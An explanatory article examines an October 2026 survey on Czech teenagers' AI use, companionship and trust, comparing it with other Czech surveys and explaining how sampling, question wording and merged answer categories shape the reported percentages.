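# Czech teenagers and AI: the October 2026 survey and the evidence around it

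## What the October 2026 survey reported

A survey reported in October 2026 found that three-fifths of Czech teenagers regularly use AI. Some of them treat it as a companion and confide their problems to it. The vast majority fully trust the information it gives them.

The survey's organizer, funder, sample size, age range and exact questions could not be established. These details matter because the wording of a question and the choice of respondents can change a percentage considerably. Only the first of the three findings includes a number. The others use "some", which could mean one teenager in twenty or one in three, and "the vast majority", which has no fixed lower limit.

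The third finding is the most striking and the hardest to take at face value, because a teenager who trusts AI with reservations might still tick "yes" when a questionnaire asks whether it is trustworthy. For example, a teenager might use a textbook to check a date a chatbot gave them, but follow the same chatbot's pancake recipe without checking it.

Two other Czech surveys were in the news in September and October 2026 and are easy to confuse with this one, though neither has any known link to it. On 3 September, Blesk's *Pražské děti hledají pomoc u AI* (2026) reported on a study of more than ten thousand Prague pupils. Prague's city hall commissioned that study, according to Novinky.cz's *První láska z dotykové obrazovky* (2026). The other survey, a June poll of more than 1,700 people by the agency PAQ Research, covered adults and came up at a conference on AI and mental health on 13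 October.

According to Týden.cz's *Psychologa nahrazuje chatbot* (2026), Prime Minister Andrej Babiš said at the October conference that a child who confides in a computer has to know that the answer is correct. No chatbot can guarantee that, but a teenager who trusts one without reservation acts as if it can. The health ministry plans to write recommendations on AI for the public and for specialists. Dita Protopopová, the government's commissioner for mental health, expects the project to run until 2028.

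### Chatbots, companion apps and confiding

In surveys like these, "AI" usually means generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or other content on request. But the term also covers software that picks the next video in a social media feed or translates web pages, so a teenager who says "I never use AI" may well use it every day.

A chatbot is a generative AI program that people use by conversing with it. The best-known examples are ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude. Each is built on a language model, a program that contains billions of adjustable numbers. Developers use an enormous body of text to adjust these numbers until the model predicts well how a piece of writing continues. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good replies, so that it responds to a question with an answer instead of, say, a list of similar questions. When someone types a message,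 the program takes the conversation so far as input and produces its reply a small piece at a time, with each piece depending on everything before it. Many chatbots can also search the web and add what they find to the input. Some store details about the user between conversations.

A chatbot produces wrong answers by the same process as right ones, often in the same fluent and confident prose, so the tone of a reply is a poor guide to whether it is true. Because the earlier conversation is part of the input, a reply can also include the name of a friend or the details of a quarrel that the user mentioned ten minutes before, which makes the exchange feel more personal than a page of search results.

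A companion app is a chatbot designed to act as a friend, partner or character. Replika, one of the older ones, gives each user a single character with a name and a face, and its main purpose is conversation with that character. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT lets users ask for whatever they want, such as an essay plan or computer code. Both run on the same kind of technology.

In practice, general chatbots and companion apps overlap. Anyone can ask a general chatbot to play a friend, and many personal conversations need no role-play. So the Czech teenagers who reported using AI "as a companion" may include some who have never installed a companion app. A boy might ask ChatGPT for help with an equation and then, in the same window, tell it about his parents' divorce.

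Here, "confiding" means telling any kind of chatbot about personal problems or feelings. *Útěk od reálných kontaktů* (2026), a news item from the Czech radio station Impuls, opens with the example of a primary school child who likes a classmate and asks a chatbot how to tell her without being laughed at and how to invite her on a date. Most adults would find that harmless, but the term also covers a teenager writing to a chatbot about self-harm.

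Confiding can also cover several activities. Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European online-safety platform, presents results from an online survey of 500 people aged 11 to 17 under the heading of AI as a "digital confidant". The survey had separate entries for getting advice about heartbreak, stress or conflicts, discussing worries or feelings, friendly conversation, flirting, and practising a conversation that the young person means to have with someone real. Practising could lead to more human contact, while long evenings of friendly conversation with a chatbot might lead to less. The Czech finding, as reported, groups companionship and confiding together and doesn't indicate which of these things the teenagers were doing.

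### Who counts as a Czech teenager

Czech children normally start basic school (*základní škola*) at six and spend nine years there. The first stage covers grades one to five. The second stage, grades six to nine, corresponds to lower secondary school elsewhere and takes pupils from about 11 to 15. Compulsory schooling then ends, but most young people continue to an upper secondary school (*střední škola*), which may be academic, technical or vocational, and leave at 18 or 19. A minority transfer at about 11 or 13 to a long-course grammar school that covers both lower and upper secondary education.

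The teenage years, from 13 to 19, therefore begin in the middle of the second stage and run to the end of upper secondary school. They include both children whose parents may still decide which apps go on their phones and adults who can vote. Czech studies often recruit by school stage rather than age, as the Prague study did, so a sample of second-stage and upper secondary pupils will usually include some 11- and 12-year-olds. Knowing whether the October survey covered all the teenage years, only some of them, or a few younger children as well would greatly help in interpreting its results.

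### How common AI use is in the Czech Republic

Official statistics provide a good comparison for the first finding, at least for older teenagers. *More Than Half of Czech Republic's Population Uses AI* (Prague Daily News, 2026) reports Czech Statistical Office figures for people aged 16 and over. In the first half of 2026, 56 per cent of them used AI applications such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, up from 32 per cent a year earlier. Use rose in every age group, including from 4 to 17 per cent among people over 65.

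Martin Mana, a head of department at the office, told Prague Daily News that more than 90 per cent of people aged 16 to 24, the youngest group the office counts, used AI. Sedlák's article on the technology site Lupa.cz, *Mladí bez ní nedají ránu a přidávají se i senioři*, gives the figure as exactly 90 per cent, though the difference may be due to rounding. Mana said it is mainly young people who use AI to search for information, hold conversations, create texts or write code.

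Use at work accounts for only part of the national total. About a third of working people use AI for their jobs, including 46 per cent of the self-employed and 31 per cent of employees. The share is 44 per cent among workers aged 25 to 34. It is 63 per cent among working graduates, compared with 14 per cent among workers with only basic schooling.

Lack of internet access explains some of the gap in AI use between young and old, but almost none of the differences among young people. In 2026, more than 99 per cent of people under 55 used the internet, compared with only 40 per cent of those over 75. Among everyone aged 16 and over, 89 per cent used the internet and 56 per cent used AI, so a little over three-fifths of internet users used AI.

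These numbers are more trustworthy than most polling on AI because the method is public and the sample is large. The Czech Statistical Office conducts its *Sample Survey on ICT Usage in Households and by Individuals* every year, in coordination with its labour force survey. Interviewers already visiting a household for that survey arrange a second set of questions, with one questionnaire for each member aged 16 or over. In 2025, 5,788 people from 3,963 households took part. Statisticians across the European Union collect the same data, so the results can be compared between countries.

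If the 2026 round was of similar size, and 16- to 24-year-olds made up about a tenth of it, the figure for that group is based on some 600 people. Chance alone would then usually move it by two or three percentage points in either direction. That makes the difference between "90" and "over 90" unimportant, but it is far too little to cast doubt on the general picture. The main limitation is that the survey covered no one under 16, which leaves out about half of the teenage years.

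The three-fifths figure is lower than the Statistical Office's 90 per cent, most likely because it covers only people who use AI "regularly", while the Statistical Office counts anyone who used it at all during the period. The share who count as regular users depends on the frequency a pollster chooses, as CVVM's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) shows. CVVM, the public opinion research centre at the Czech Academy of Sciences, asked the Czech public in late March and early April 2026 how often they used AI tools. Some 51 per cent used them at least once a week, 21 per cent less often, and 27 per cent never. Among people aged 15 to 29, 45 per cent used them at least once a day.

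In spring 2026 a little under half of young Czechs used AI daily, and in the first half of the year roughly nine in ten of a slightly different group of young Czechs used it at least sometimes. Sixty per cent falls between these figures, about where one would expect if "regularly" meant several times a week. On this evidence the first finding is believable and not especially dramatic.

The comparison is loose. CVVM's group includes people as old as 29, and neither source covers 13- and 14-year-olds, who may use AI less than older teenagers. The two sources also disagree about the population as a whole. CVVM found that 72 per cent of respondents used AI at least occasionally, while the Statistical Office found 56 per cent. "Tools based on AI" is broader than "applications such as ChatGPT", which could account for some of the difference. National use also rose by 24 percentage points in a year,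 so surveys taken in October and March would capture somewhat different levels of use.

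## How survey questions about AI use and trust produce their percentages

CVVM's 72 per cent and the Statistical Office's 56 per cent describe the same country within a few months of each other, and it is possible that neither organisation made a mistake. A pollster decides whom to approach, and some of those people answer by choosing from the options offered. An analyst then divides one count by another, often after adding several answers together, and a journalist may shorten the result further. Any of these steps can move a percentage by ten points, and some can change what it means.

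### Who takes part

Age limits strongly affect the results of surveys of teenagers because AI use rises steeply around age 12 or 13. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports figures from Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's media. Nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion app, and by age 13 nearly three-quarters had. The survey's headline figure would have been higher if it had left out the under-13s.

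The upper age limit has a similar effect. A newspaper could fairly use "young Czechs" for people aged 16 to 34 or for those aged 16 to 24, but the two groups had different rates of AI use in 2025. *AI v Česku* (2026), an infographic from the Czech Statistical Office (ČSÚ), reports that 66 per cent of the wider group used AI that year. *Three quarters of the Czech Internet already use AI* (2026), an article by the Czech AI company alphai.cz, quotes Eurostat data that put the figure for the narrower group at 78.5 per cent.

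The percentages also depend on how the pollster finds people. In a probability sample, people are invited at random, and everyone in the population has a known chance of being invited. Much commercial polling instead uses online panels, pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys. CEDMO (2026), a Central European project that monitors disinformation, had the polling company Ipsos pick respondents from such a panel by quota. In quota sampling, the pollster works out how many people of each sex, age group and so on it needs, then fills those places. The sample then resembles the country in age and sex, but it may still contain too many people who like computers, since people who don't are unlikely to join an online panel.

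An online survey can have a strong sample. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 1,458 American teenagers and their parents online in autumn 2025. Ipsos recruited the teenagers through parents who already belonged to its KnowledgePanel, whose members it selects at random.

Some people invited to a survey don't take part. The questionnaire for *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026), a study by the Digital Wellness Lab, an American research centre, opens with a consent statement and an instruction to leave for anyone who disagrees, followed by screening questions. Surveys that go through parents need both the parent and the teenager to agree, and surveys in schools miss whoever is absent that day. These gaps have little effect on the percentages if the missing teenagers use AI about as much as the others, but teenagers who skip school or whose parents refuse all surveys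 may well have different habits.

### What the margin of error covers

Even a perfect random sample will differ a little from the population by luck. The usual formula for the margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who gave a certain answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of people who answered. The expression under the root measures how widely results would scatter if the pollster repeated the survey many times. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a range wide enough to include the true figure in about 95 of every 100 such surveys.

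For the three-fifths in the October survey, p is 0.6 and p(1 − p) is 0.24. With 500 respondents, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.24 / 500) = 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points in either direction. With 1,000 respondents, it is 3.0 points. Halving the margin requires four times as many respondents, which is why few pollsters survey far more than one or two thousand people.

The margin of error is larger for smaller groups within a sample. If 100 of those 1,000 teenagers confided in a chatbot, and half said it had helped, the margin on that 50% would be nearly ten percentage points.

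The formula assumes that the pollster picked each person separately. School studies often pick whole classes, because it is far easier to visit 40 classrooms than to track down 1,000 pupils in 1,000 different ones. Classmates have the same teachers and often copy each other's habits, so the twenty-fifth pupil in a class adds less information than a stranger from another town would. Statisticians express this likeness as the intra-class correlation, which is 0 if classmates are no more alike than any other pupils and 1 if they all give the same answer. The loss of information is the design effect:

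1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of pupils per class and r is the intra-class correlation. With 25 pupils per class and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2. Ten thousand pupils then give about as much information as 4,500 chosen individually. For a result of 60 per cent, the margin of error rises from about 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points. Sampling error is therefore a minor concern for a study the size of the Prague one, even if the researchers surveyed whole classes.

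Weighting also widens the margin of error. The Media Insight Project's *The Evolving News Landscape* (2026), an American survey about news, interviewed 1,092 adults and 1,009 teenagers. The simple formula gives a margin of at most 2.1 points for a sample of 2,101, but the published margin for the whole group is 3.9, about what a simple random sample of 630 people would give. Most of the difference is probably due to teenagers making up almost half the sample but far less than half the population, so each adult had to count for much more than each teenager in any combined figure.

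None of these calculations can correct a biased sample. Suppose half of all teenagers use AI regularly, and 6 per cent of regular users accept an invitation to a survey about AI, compared with 4 per cent of other teenagers. Regular users will then make up 60 per cent of respondents. If the pollster sends ten times as many invitations, the margin of error will shrink, but the result will still be 60 per cent instead of 50. The Media Insight Project warns in its notes that sampling error is only one of many possible sources of error.

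The margin of error has an even weaker basis for online panels of volunteers, because nobody knows how likely any given person was to be in the sample. For this reason, some pollsters publish a different figure. Ipsos (2026) gave an online poll of 1,120 American adults a "credibility interval" of 3.6 points, where the simple formula would have given 2.9. A credibility interval comes from a statistical model, and its accuracy depends on the model's assumptions, including that people in the panel resemble those outside it.

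### What the question asks

Respondents' answers depend on what they understand "AI" to mean. CVVM told them it meant generative AI, so a broader reading of the term is less likely to explain why its figure is higher than the Statistical Office's. The Digital Wellness Lab gave ChatGPT, Snapchat's My AI and Character.AI as examples of chatbots. Without those examples, a teenager who chats with a character every evening might not have thought of it as "AI".

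The percentage also depends on the period the question covers. Someone who tried ChatGPT once, in 2023, counts as having "ever used" AI but not as having used it in the past three months, the period behind the Czech Statistical Office's 2025 figure.

"Regularly" is vaguer than either. MediaGuru's *AI se v Česku stává běžným nástrojem, důvěra ale zůstává problémem*, a report in a Czech trade magazine, cites an Ipsos finding that four in ten people in Czechia use AI regularly. That is consistent with CVVM's 51 per cent for at least weekly use if "regularly" means more often than weekly, but one respondent may take it to mean every day and another once a week.

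The form of a trust question can also bias the answers. People tend to agree with statements in a questionnaire, particularly when they have no firm opinion, so "Do you agree that information from AI is trustworthy?" will usually get more agreement than a question that offers trust and distrust as equal choices.

### The base of a percentage

News reports often leave out which group a percentage describes. The STEM institute, a Czech pollster, surveyed 1,315 people online from 22 to 30 April 2026. According to an article on alphai.cz, the results apply to internet users, not the whole adult population. About 59 per cent used AI regularly or occasionally, and another 12 per cent had at least tried it. Together they make up the 71 per cent with some experience of AI, which the article's headline gives as "three quarters".

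Comparing this with a survey of everyone requires adding back the people who are offline. Since 89 per cent of people are online, STEM's 71 per cent becomes about 63 per cent of the population, and its 59 per cent about 53, assuming nobody offline uses AI. The Statistical Office's 56 per cent lies between the two, so the sources agree fairly well when the base is the same.

The STEM figures are less helpful for measuring growth. In April 2025 the institute found that 38 per cent of all adults had ever used AI. Its new figure is 71 per cent, but part of the rise comes from counting only internet users. Alphai.cz makes this point, then suggests that leaving out people who have never been online would bring the Statistical Office's 32 per cent for 2025 close to STEM's new figure. But those people are about 8 per cent of the population, so removing them raises 32 per cent only to about 35. Most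 of the gap must come from a year of rapid growth and from counting people who had merely tried AI.

Readers can also mistake a percentage of a subgroup for a percentage of everyone. According to Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era*, 70 per cent of American teenagers use AI for schoolwork, and nearly two-thirds "of those" use it in ways that hand over critical thinking, which is a little under half of all teenagers. Without the words "of those", the figure would read as nearly two-thirds of all teenagers. In the Czech Statistical Office's infographic, 24 per cent of AI users used it for study, which is about 8 per cent of everyone aged 16 to 74.

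A survey percentage depends partly on whether the total includes people who answer "don't know". McClain, Anderson and colleagues report that in the Pew survey, 59 per cent of American teenagers think cheating with AI happens regularly at their school, while 15 per cent are unsure. Excluding the unsure teenagers raises the figure to 69 per cent.

### How "rather trust" becomes "trust"

Analysts often combine neighbouring answers to make a result easier to read. In the same Pew survey, "regular occurrence" covers every teenager who said cheating happened at least somewhat often, but only about a third said it happened extremely or very often.

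IGC, a civics institute at Florida State University, also combined answers in a chart (IGC, 2026). It asked respondents how accurate it is to say that the American constitution obliges Facebook to let everyone express themselves freely on its pages. They could choose "very accurate", "somewhat accurate", "somewhat inaccurate" or "very inaccurate", and the chart merges the last two. This does little harm, because the statement is false and the aim was to count the people who knew that. The chart's note also prints the full question, so readers can see what was merged.

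Merging answer categories in a question about trust can remove the information a reader wants. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 teenagers, 600 use AI regularly, and only those 600 are asked whether they trust the information it gives them. Ninety say they fully trust it, 390 rather trust it, 90 rather distrust it and 30 do not trust it at all.

| What the analyst counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
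| Regular users who fully or rather trust AI | 480 of 600 | 80% |
| Regular users who fully or rather trust AI, as a share of all teenagers | 480 of 1,000 | 48% |
| Regular users who fully trust AI | 90 of 600 | 15% |
| Regular users who fully trust AI, as a share of all teenagers | 90 of 1,000 | 9% |

All four results are correct. A press release could truthfully say that the vast majority of teenage users trust AI, and a journalist could turn that into "trust it without reservation". Yet five out of six regular users in this invented survey chose a weaker answer. It is impossible to tell whether this happened to the October finding without the original scale. The words "without reservation" would be justified only if the questionnaire had an option that strong and most respondents picked it.

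### What people mean by trusting AI

Most surveys measure trust in AI as a general source of information, which is different from trust in a particular answer. A girl who thinks well of ChatGPT may still disbelieve it when it puts her home town in the wrong region. Whether she acts on an answer also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. She might try a revision plan she doubts, since the worst outcome is a wasted afternoon, but refuse to take a dose of medicine that a chatbot recommends even though she thinks it is probably right. Checking answers is a behaviour, and the best evidence of whether teenagers do it comes from watching them.

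Some questionnaires separate attitudes from intentions. In October 2023, IRTIS, an internet research team at Masaryk University in Brno, surveyed 4,775 adult Czech internet users about their general use of AI, their willingness to look for health information with it, and their trust in the health recommendations it might give. The data are too old to show what people think now, but separating these questions is useful because a person can be willing to ask a chatbot about a rash without trusting the answer.

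People also use "trust" to mean feeling safe enough to talk, which has little to do with accuracy. The Knight Foundation's *Young People and the Future of Free Expression*, published on 13 October 2026, shows how easily the two meanings get mixed up. The American foundation, which supports journalism and free speech, worked with Ipsos to ask high-school students and young adults where they felt free to express themselves. Respondents felt most free in personal and private spaces, "like home and increasingly AI chatbots", and least free in places such as classrooms and workplaces.

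That same day the technologist Ben Werdmuller linked to the study in a blog post titled *Young people trust AI more than the people in their lives* (Werdmuller, 2026). To support the title, he reported that 48 per cent of high-school respondents who used chatbots felt freer to speak to them than to the people in their lives. In his summary line, he described this as 48 per cent of young people who use AI trusting it more than the humans around them.

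The headline extends a finding about high-school chatbot users to young people in general, and implies that it holds for most of them, when the figure was a little under half. More importantly, it replaces freedom to speak with trust. The Knight Foundation's overview contains nothing about whether young people believe what chatbots tell them. A teenager may talk openly to a chatbot because it won't gossip or look shocked, without taking its advice seriously. Werdmuller is more careful in the post itself. He suggests that young people expect AI not to judge them, and he worries that the companies behind chatbots can analyse these supposedly private conversations.

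The October survey reportedly covers both confiding in AI and trusting it, so readers could also confuse the two here. A high figure for one would not be evidence for the other.

### Answering at school, at home and online

Teenagers' answers also depend on who might see them. People generally admit to more embarrassing behaviour on a form they fill in alone than to an interviewer. In studies of drugs, drinking and similar subjects, teenagers have tended to report more at school than at home, where a parent may be in the next room.

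School has drawbacks too, since a pupil whose neighbour can see the page may not want to admit to telling a chatbot about being lonely. The Knight Foundation found that classrooms are among the places where young Americans feel least free to speak up, although speaking up is riskier than ticking a box on an anonymous form. In Knight Foundation's *The Future of the First Amendment* (2026), the companion report on 18- to 29-year-olds, about one in four gave fear of negative consequences as a reason for holding back opinions around classmates, professors or colleagues.

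Teenagers are therefore more likely to under-report confiding in AI than to exaggerate it, especially in surveys that recruit them through their parents, since some of the problems they confide will be about those parents. Pupils may hide using AI for homework if their school forbids it, or overstate it if everyone else seems to be doing it.

Answers about trust can be biased in opposite directions. Teenagers who have been taught about AI's mistakes know they are expected to say "I always check", and some will say it even if they don't. This would lower the share who report complete trust, while people's tendency to agree with statements in a questionnaire would raise it. Which effect is stronger depends on the wording of the question and the setting.

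## Czech surveys of how children and teenagers use AI

The most detailed figures on what Czech children do with AI come from Masaryk University in Brno. In May and June 2025, its researchers surveyed 2,607 pupils aged 9 to 17 in 99 schools. Trained interviewers from the agency Focus gave the pupils an online questionnaire at school. The survey was the Czech part of EU Kids Online, a research network that has studied children's internet use across Europe since 2006. *Generative artificial intelligence through the eyes of Czech children and adolescents* (Jaron Bedrosova, Dvorak and colleagues, February 2026) presents the results on AI.

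A team at Palacký University in Olomouc reached far more pupils with a looser method. In April 2025 the team, which runs the online safety project E-Bezpečí, sent a questionnaire to teachers at every basic and upper secondary school in the country. By mid-May, 53,119 people had answered, 42,772 of them aged 13 to 17. Safer Internet Centrum, the national online-safety centre, published the results in a series of releases, *Čeští žáci v online světě 2025* (2025).

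The Olomouc researchers compared their sample with official statistics on sex, type of school and region. They don't mention a comparison by age, and the sample has about twice as many 14-year-olds as 17-year-olds. The teachers who passed on the questionnaire may also have been particularly interested in online safety, so their pupils may not be typical.

### What pupils use AI for

The Brno researchers first gave pupils a short definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini, DALL-E and Midjourney as examples. Pupils then read a list of seven purposes plus "something else" and ticked everything they had used it for in the past month.

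| Purpose in the past month | All | Ages 9–11 | Ages 12–14 | Ages 15–17 | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing essays or stories for school | 42.0% | 24.0% | 47.6% | 53.6% | 41.2% | 42.6% |
| Summarising or explaining a longer text | 39.0% | 15.7% | 39.6% | 60.5% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| Recommendations on what to do, watch, listen to or buy | 29.5% | 16.9% | 30.2% | 40.7% | 30.4% | 28.3% |
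| Creating images or videos | 23.4% | 18.2% | 24.0% | 27.9% | 20.3% | 26.5% |
| Talking about worries and getting advice | 22.0% | 13.4% | 19.3% | 32.9% | 26.3% | 17.3% |
| Advice on physical health or fitness | 20.8% | 10.5% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 22.3% | 18.9% |
| Creating deepfakes | 4.2% | 4.6% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 2.2% | 5.9% |
| Something else | 50.3% | 64.2% | 48.7% | 38.8% | 47.8% | 53.1% |

The share using AI to write essays doubles between the youngest and middle age groups, then rises only slightly. The share using it to summarise keeps rising, reaching three-fifths among 15- to 17-year-olds. That one activity alone matches the October 2026 figure for regular use, although doing something once in a month is a much looser criterion than doing it regularly.

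Most differences between girls and boys are small. The largest is in talking about worries, at nine percentage points.

Making deepfakes, which are realistic fake photos or videos of real people, is the rarest use and the only named one that doesn't become more common with age. More pupils seem to be targeted by deepfakes than make them. In its first release from the Olomouc survey, Safer Internet Centrum reported that 6 per cent of girls and 9 per cent of boys said someone had used AI to "undress" a photo of them. Both results can be true, since one classmate can target several people and the Brno question covered only the past month.

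The Brno team also interviewed 16 pupils aged 13 to 17, and their accounts show that pupils who tick the survey's essay option can be using AI in very different ways. A 13-year-old boy asked for the outline of an eight-slide presentation, then looked things up elsewhere and expanded it himself. According to the EU Kids Online (2026) report on 20 countries, a 16-year-old girl told a chatbot to rewrite reports that classmates had sent her and handed in the result unchanged. She also had it explain lessons she had missed and help her choose a hair colour.

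Czech interviewees said they often switched to English when using chatbots, and young people in several countries found chatbots more reliable in English than in their own language. A 14-year-old Czech boy whose English was weak mostly used Czech, so he may have got poorer answers than some of his classmates.

### How many use it at all

According to the Brno survey, every pupil surveyed had used generative AI in the past month, which is hard to believe. In EU Kids Online's comparison of 17 countries, which covers ages 9 to 16, the average was 72 per cent, and Austria, the next highest country after Czechia, reached 94 per cent. Among 9- and 10-year-olds, the average was 45 per cent, but the Czech figure was again 100 per cent.

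The "something else" box probably explains most of this. Czech pupils ticked it more than pupils in any other country, and the youngest ticked it most, reversing the age pattern for nearly every other answer. Jaron Bedrosova and colleagues suggest that younger children may use AI in ways that were not on the list, or may struggle to describe what they do. A simpler explanation is that the Czech form had no obvious place for "I haven't used it", so children who hadn't used AI ticked "something else".

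If that is right, the survey still provides a minimum for the share of pupils who use AI for at least one of the named purposes. Everyone ticked at least one box, so the 49.7 per cent who left "something else" blank must have ticked a named purpose. Among 15- to 17-year-olds, the minimum is 61 per cent. The true shares are higher, because many pupils will have ticked both "something else" and a named purpose.

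The analysts may instead have treated pupils who ticked nothing as missing answers and left them out. The percentages in the table would then describe only AI users and overstate how common each activity is among all pupils. The steep fall in "something else" with age fits the first explanation better, but doesn't rule out this one.

Slovak figures are a rough check, since pupils in both countries answered the same question and gave fairly similar answers about most activities. In Slovakia, 82 per cent of 13- and 14-year-olds and 90 per cent of 15- and 16-year-olds had used AI in the past month. Slovak pupils used it somewhat more for schoolwork than Czech pupils did, so the Czech figures may have been a little lower.

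The Olomouc survey also suggests that most teenagers have used AI. Some of its results come from 37,989 pupils who had communicated with AI in some form. If all of them were aged 13 to 17, as the release implies, they made up 89 per cent of respondents in that age group.

A STEM institute survey for the non-profit organisation Nekrachni found a much lower figure. Of the 1,536 pupils aged 11 to 19 surveyed, 45 per cent used AI tools, according to Bate's *Survey*, a report for the Czech public broadcaster's English service. The date of the survey could not be established, but the low figure suggests that it was done earlier, when AI was less widespread. Bate also writes that 89 per cent "of pupils surveyed" used ChatGPT. That can't be true if only 45 per cent used any AI tool, so the 89 per cent must refer to the AI users, or about 40 per cent of all the pupils.

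### Talking to a chatbot as a friend

The Olomouc researchers asked pupils whether they had ever chatted with an AI chatbot as they would with a friend. A third never had, 35 per cent had only tried it, 19 per cent did it sometimes and 13 per cent regularly.

The headline figure depends on which of these answers are counted. Impuls wrote in June 2026 that a third of children talk to a chatbot as a friend, which matches the 32 per cent who chose "sometimes" or "regularly". Including those who had tried it would give two-thirds, while counting only regular users would give about one pupil in eight.

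Among girls, 38 per cent chatted this way at least sometimes, compared with 26 per cent of boys. The figure was 35 per cent for 13-year-olds and about 30 per cent for 16- and 17-year-olds. This age gap is so small that the shortage of older pupils in the sample can hardly have changed the overall result.

In the Brno survey, by contrast, talking to AI about worries rose with age, from 19 per cent at ages 12 to 14 to 33 per cent at 15 to 17. The two questions cover different behaviour, and the wording probably widened the gap. The Olomouc question gave Replika, Snapchat's My AI, Character AI and similar services as examples, but not ChatGPT. A 13-year-old who jokes with a fictional character would say yes, while a 17-year-old who asks ChatGPT about a falling-out with her mother might well say no, then tick "worries" in the Brno survey.

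The Olomouc team also asked those who had communicated with AI how it compared with talking to real friends:

| Experience | All | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt relaxed and safe, because AI doesn't judge or criticise | 19% | 23% | 15% |
| Found it easier to confide in AI than in a person | 14% | 18% | 10% |
| AI helped when they felt lonely or sad | 12% | 16% | 8% |
| Felt that AI understood them better than people do | 11% | 12% | 9% |
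| Felt rather empty or sad after the chat | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Of the 37,989 pupils mentioned above, 14 per cent found AI easier to confide in, or about 12 per cent of all respondents. Several times as many girls reported a good experience as reported feeling empty afterwards. These answers provide little evidence about lasting effects, because pupils were only recalling how a chat had felt.

In Safer Internet Centrum's results, 32 per cent agreed that it was easier to ask a chatbot about relationships or sexuality than to ask someone. A fifth used a chatbot to practise talking to a boy or girl they liked. Twenty per cent of girls and 10 per cent of boys had talked to AI about relationships, feelings or love, and 15 per cent of girls and 11 per cent of boys had told it something they would be ashamed to tell other people.

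Fewer saw it as a substitute for people. Fifteen per cent agreed that a chatbot could replace friends, and 9 per cent that it could replace a boyfriend or girlfriend. About half of each sex agreed that they didn't take the relationship seriously, because AI is only a program, and therefore didn't bother about rules or boundaries. The part about rules and boundaries perhaps makes this result less reassuring.

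### Trust and worry

The published results of these two surveys don't show what percentage of Czech pupils believe what AI tells them. EU Kids Online had an optional question on why children used AI, and one possible answer was that they trusted it more than other sources. Results for this question cover six countries, not including Czechia, and on average 12 per cent of users in those countries chose that answer.

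Even a Czech result would not show whether most teenagers trust AI completely. A teenager might trust ChatGPT completely and still leave the box blank because they trust their textbook just as much or use AI mainly to save time.

The evidence on Czech pupils' trust in AI comes from the 16 interviews. A 15-year-old girl admitted that she couldn't judge answers on subjects she knew nothing about, and said, "I kind of assume that it gives the correct answer." A 13-year-old boy used ChatGPT's web search to stop it making things up, but had noticed that it still sometimes found the wrong information. Another 13-year-old would ask AI about a runny nose but would take anything more worrying to his parents.

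Twelve of the 16 interviewees were boys, and the researchers chose only young people who used AI at least occasionally, so the interviews can't show how common each attitude is. They do show that some Czech teenagers have reservations about AI, which can depend on the subject. This makes the claim that "the vast majority trust it fully" sound too simple, though it doesn't disprove it.

The wider Brno questionnaire contains some indirect evidence. IRTIS's *Czech children and adolescents on the internet* (2026) reports that 45.7 per cent of pupils considered themselves able to verify information online, and that 40 per cent were unsure whether the first search result is necessarily the best source. Pupils who don't feel able to check an answer may accept it because they have no alternative, rather than because they trust it.

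Pupils were more wary about privacy. Only 28 per cent trusted the companies that handle their data to keep it safe. If that doubt extends to AI companies, some pupils who discuss their worries with a chatbot are not confident that the conversation will stay private.

Among Czech pupils aged 9 to 16, 38 per cent agreed that they worried about fake pictures and untrue stories made with apps and online technologies, 37 per cent disagreed and the rest were in between. But a teenager who worries about fake videos on TikTok may still trust a chatbot's explanation of photosynthesis.

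### How often they use it

The Brno survey's AI results don't include how often respondents use AI, and the Olomouc survey's include it only for friendly chats. Figures on regular use therefore have to come from less well-documented polls.

The highest figure for daily use is three-quarters of upper secondary pupils, from the headline of Masaryk University's announcement of 19 March 2026, *Tři čtvrtiny středoškoláků používají AI denně*. The sample size and question wording could not be established.

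The 75 per cent figure is well above the 45 per cent that CVVM found for daily use among people aged 15 to 29 at about the same time. Both could be correct only if daily use falls sharply after people leave school. If people of upper secondary age make up a third of CVVM's group and three-quarters of them use AI daily, the 20- to 29-year-olds would have to average only 30 per cent for the whole group to come out at 45. That is possible, since pupils have homework most days and many people in their twenties have jobs that don't involve a computer. Alternatively, the 75 per cent may refer only to pupils who use AI, or include answers such as "almost every day".

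Two other widely shared figures come from a study called AI Kompas, which reportedly found that about 72 per cent of Czech pupils regularly use AI in their free time and about 58 per cent use it to prepare for school. Both are taken here from PulseAugur's *Czech students widely use AI tools, teachers lag behind*, a machine-written summary of a social media post. They deserve little weight without the pupils' ages, details of the sample and the study's definition of "regularly".

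In January 2025, Expats.cz's *AI boom among young Czechs* (2025) reported a still higher figure from Vodafone and the pollster Ipsos, who found that almost nine in ten people aged 12 to 17 regularly used AI tools. Nearly two-thirds used them in school and four-fifths outside it. The popular tools included Duolingo, a language-learning app, so the researchers were evidently counting more than chatbots.

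Almost half of Czech secondary school students used AI in their education at least once a week, according to Brno Daily's *Three-Quarters of Czech Secondary School Students Use AI*, which reports findings by the technology companies Creative Dock and Elin.ai. This is the most useful figure for weekly use and one of the lowest. The companies also found that more than three-quarters of students "routinely" used AI this way, so roughly a third of these "routine" users must have used it less than weekly.

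The table sets these figures beside the October one. "Not established" means that the detail could not be found.

| Survey | When | Ages | Base | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos and Vodafone, via Expats.cz | Published January 2025 | 12–17 | Young people surveyed | "Regularly"; tools included Duolingo | Almost 90% |
| E-Bezpečí, via Safer Internet Centrum | April–May 2025 | 13–17 | All respondents | Had communicated with AI in some form | About 89% |
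| E-Bezpečí, via Safer Internet Centrum | April–May 2025 | 13–17 | All respondents | Chatted with AI as a friend "regularly" | 13% |
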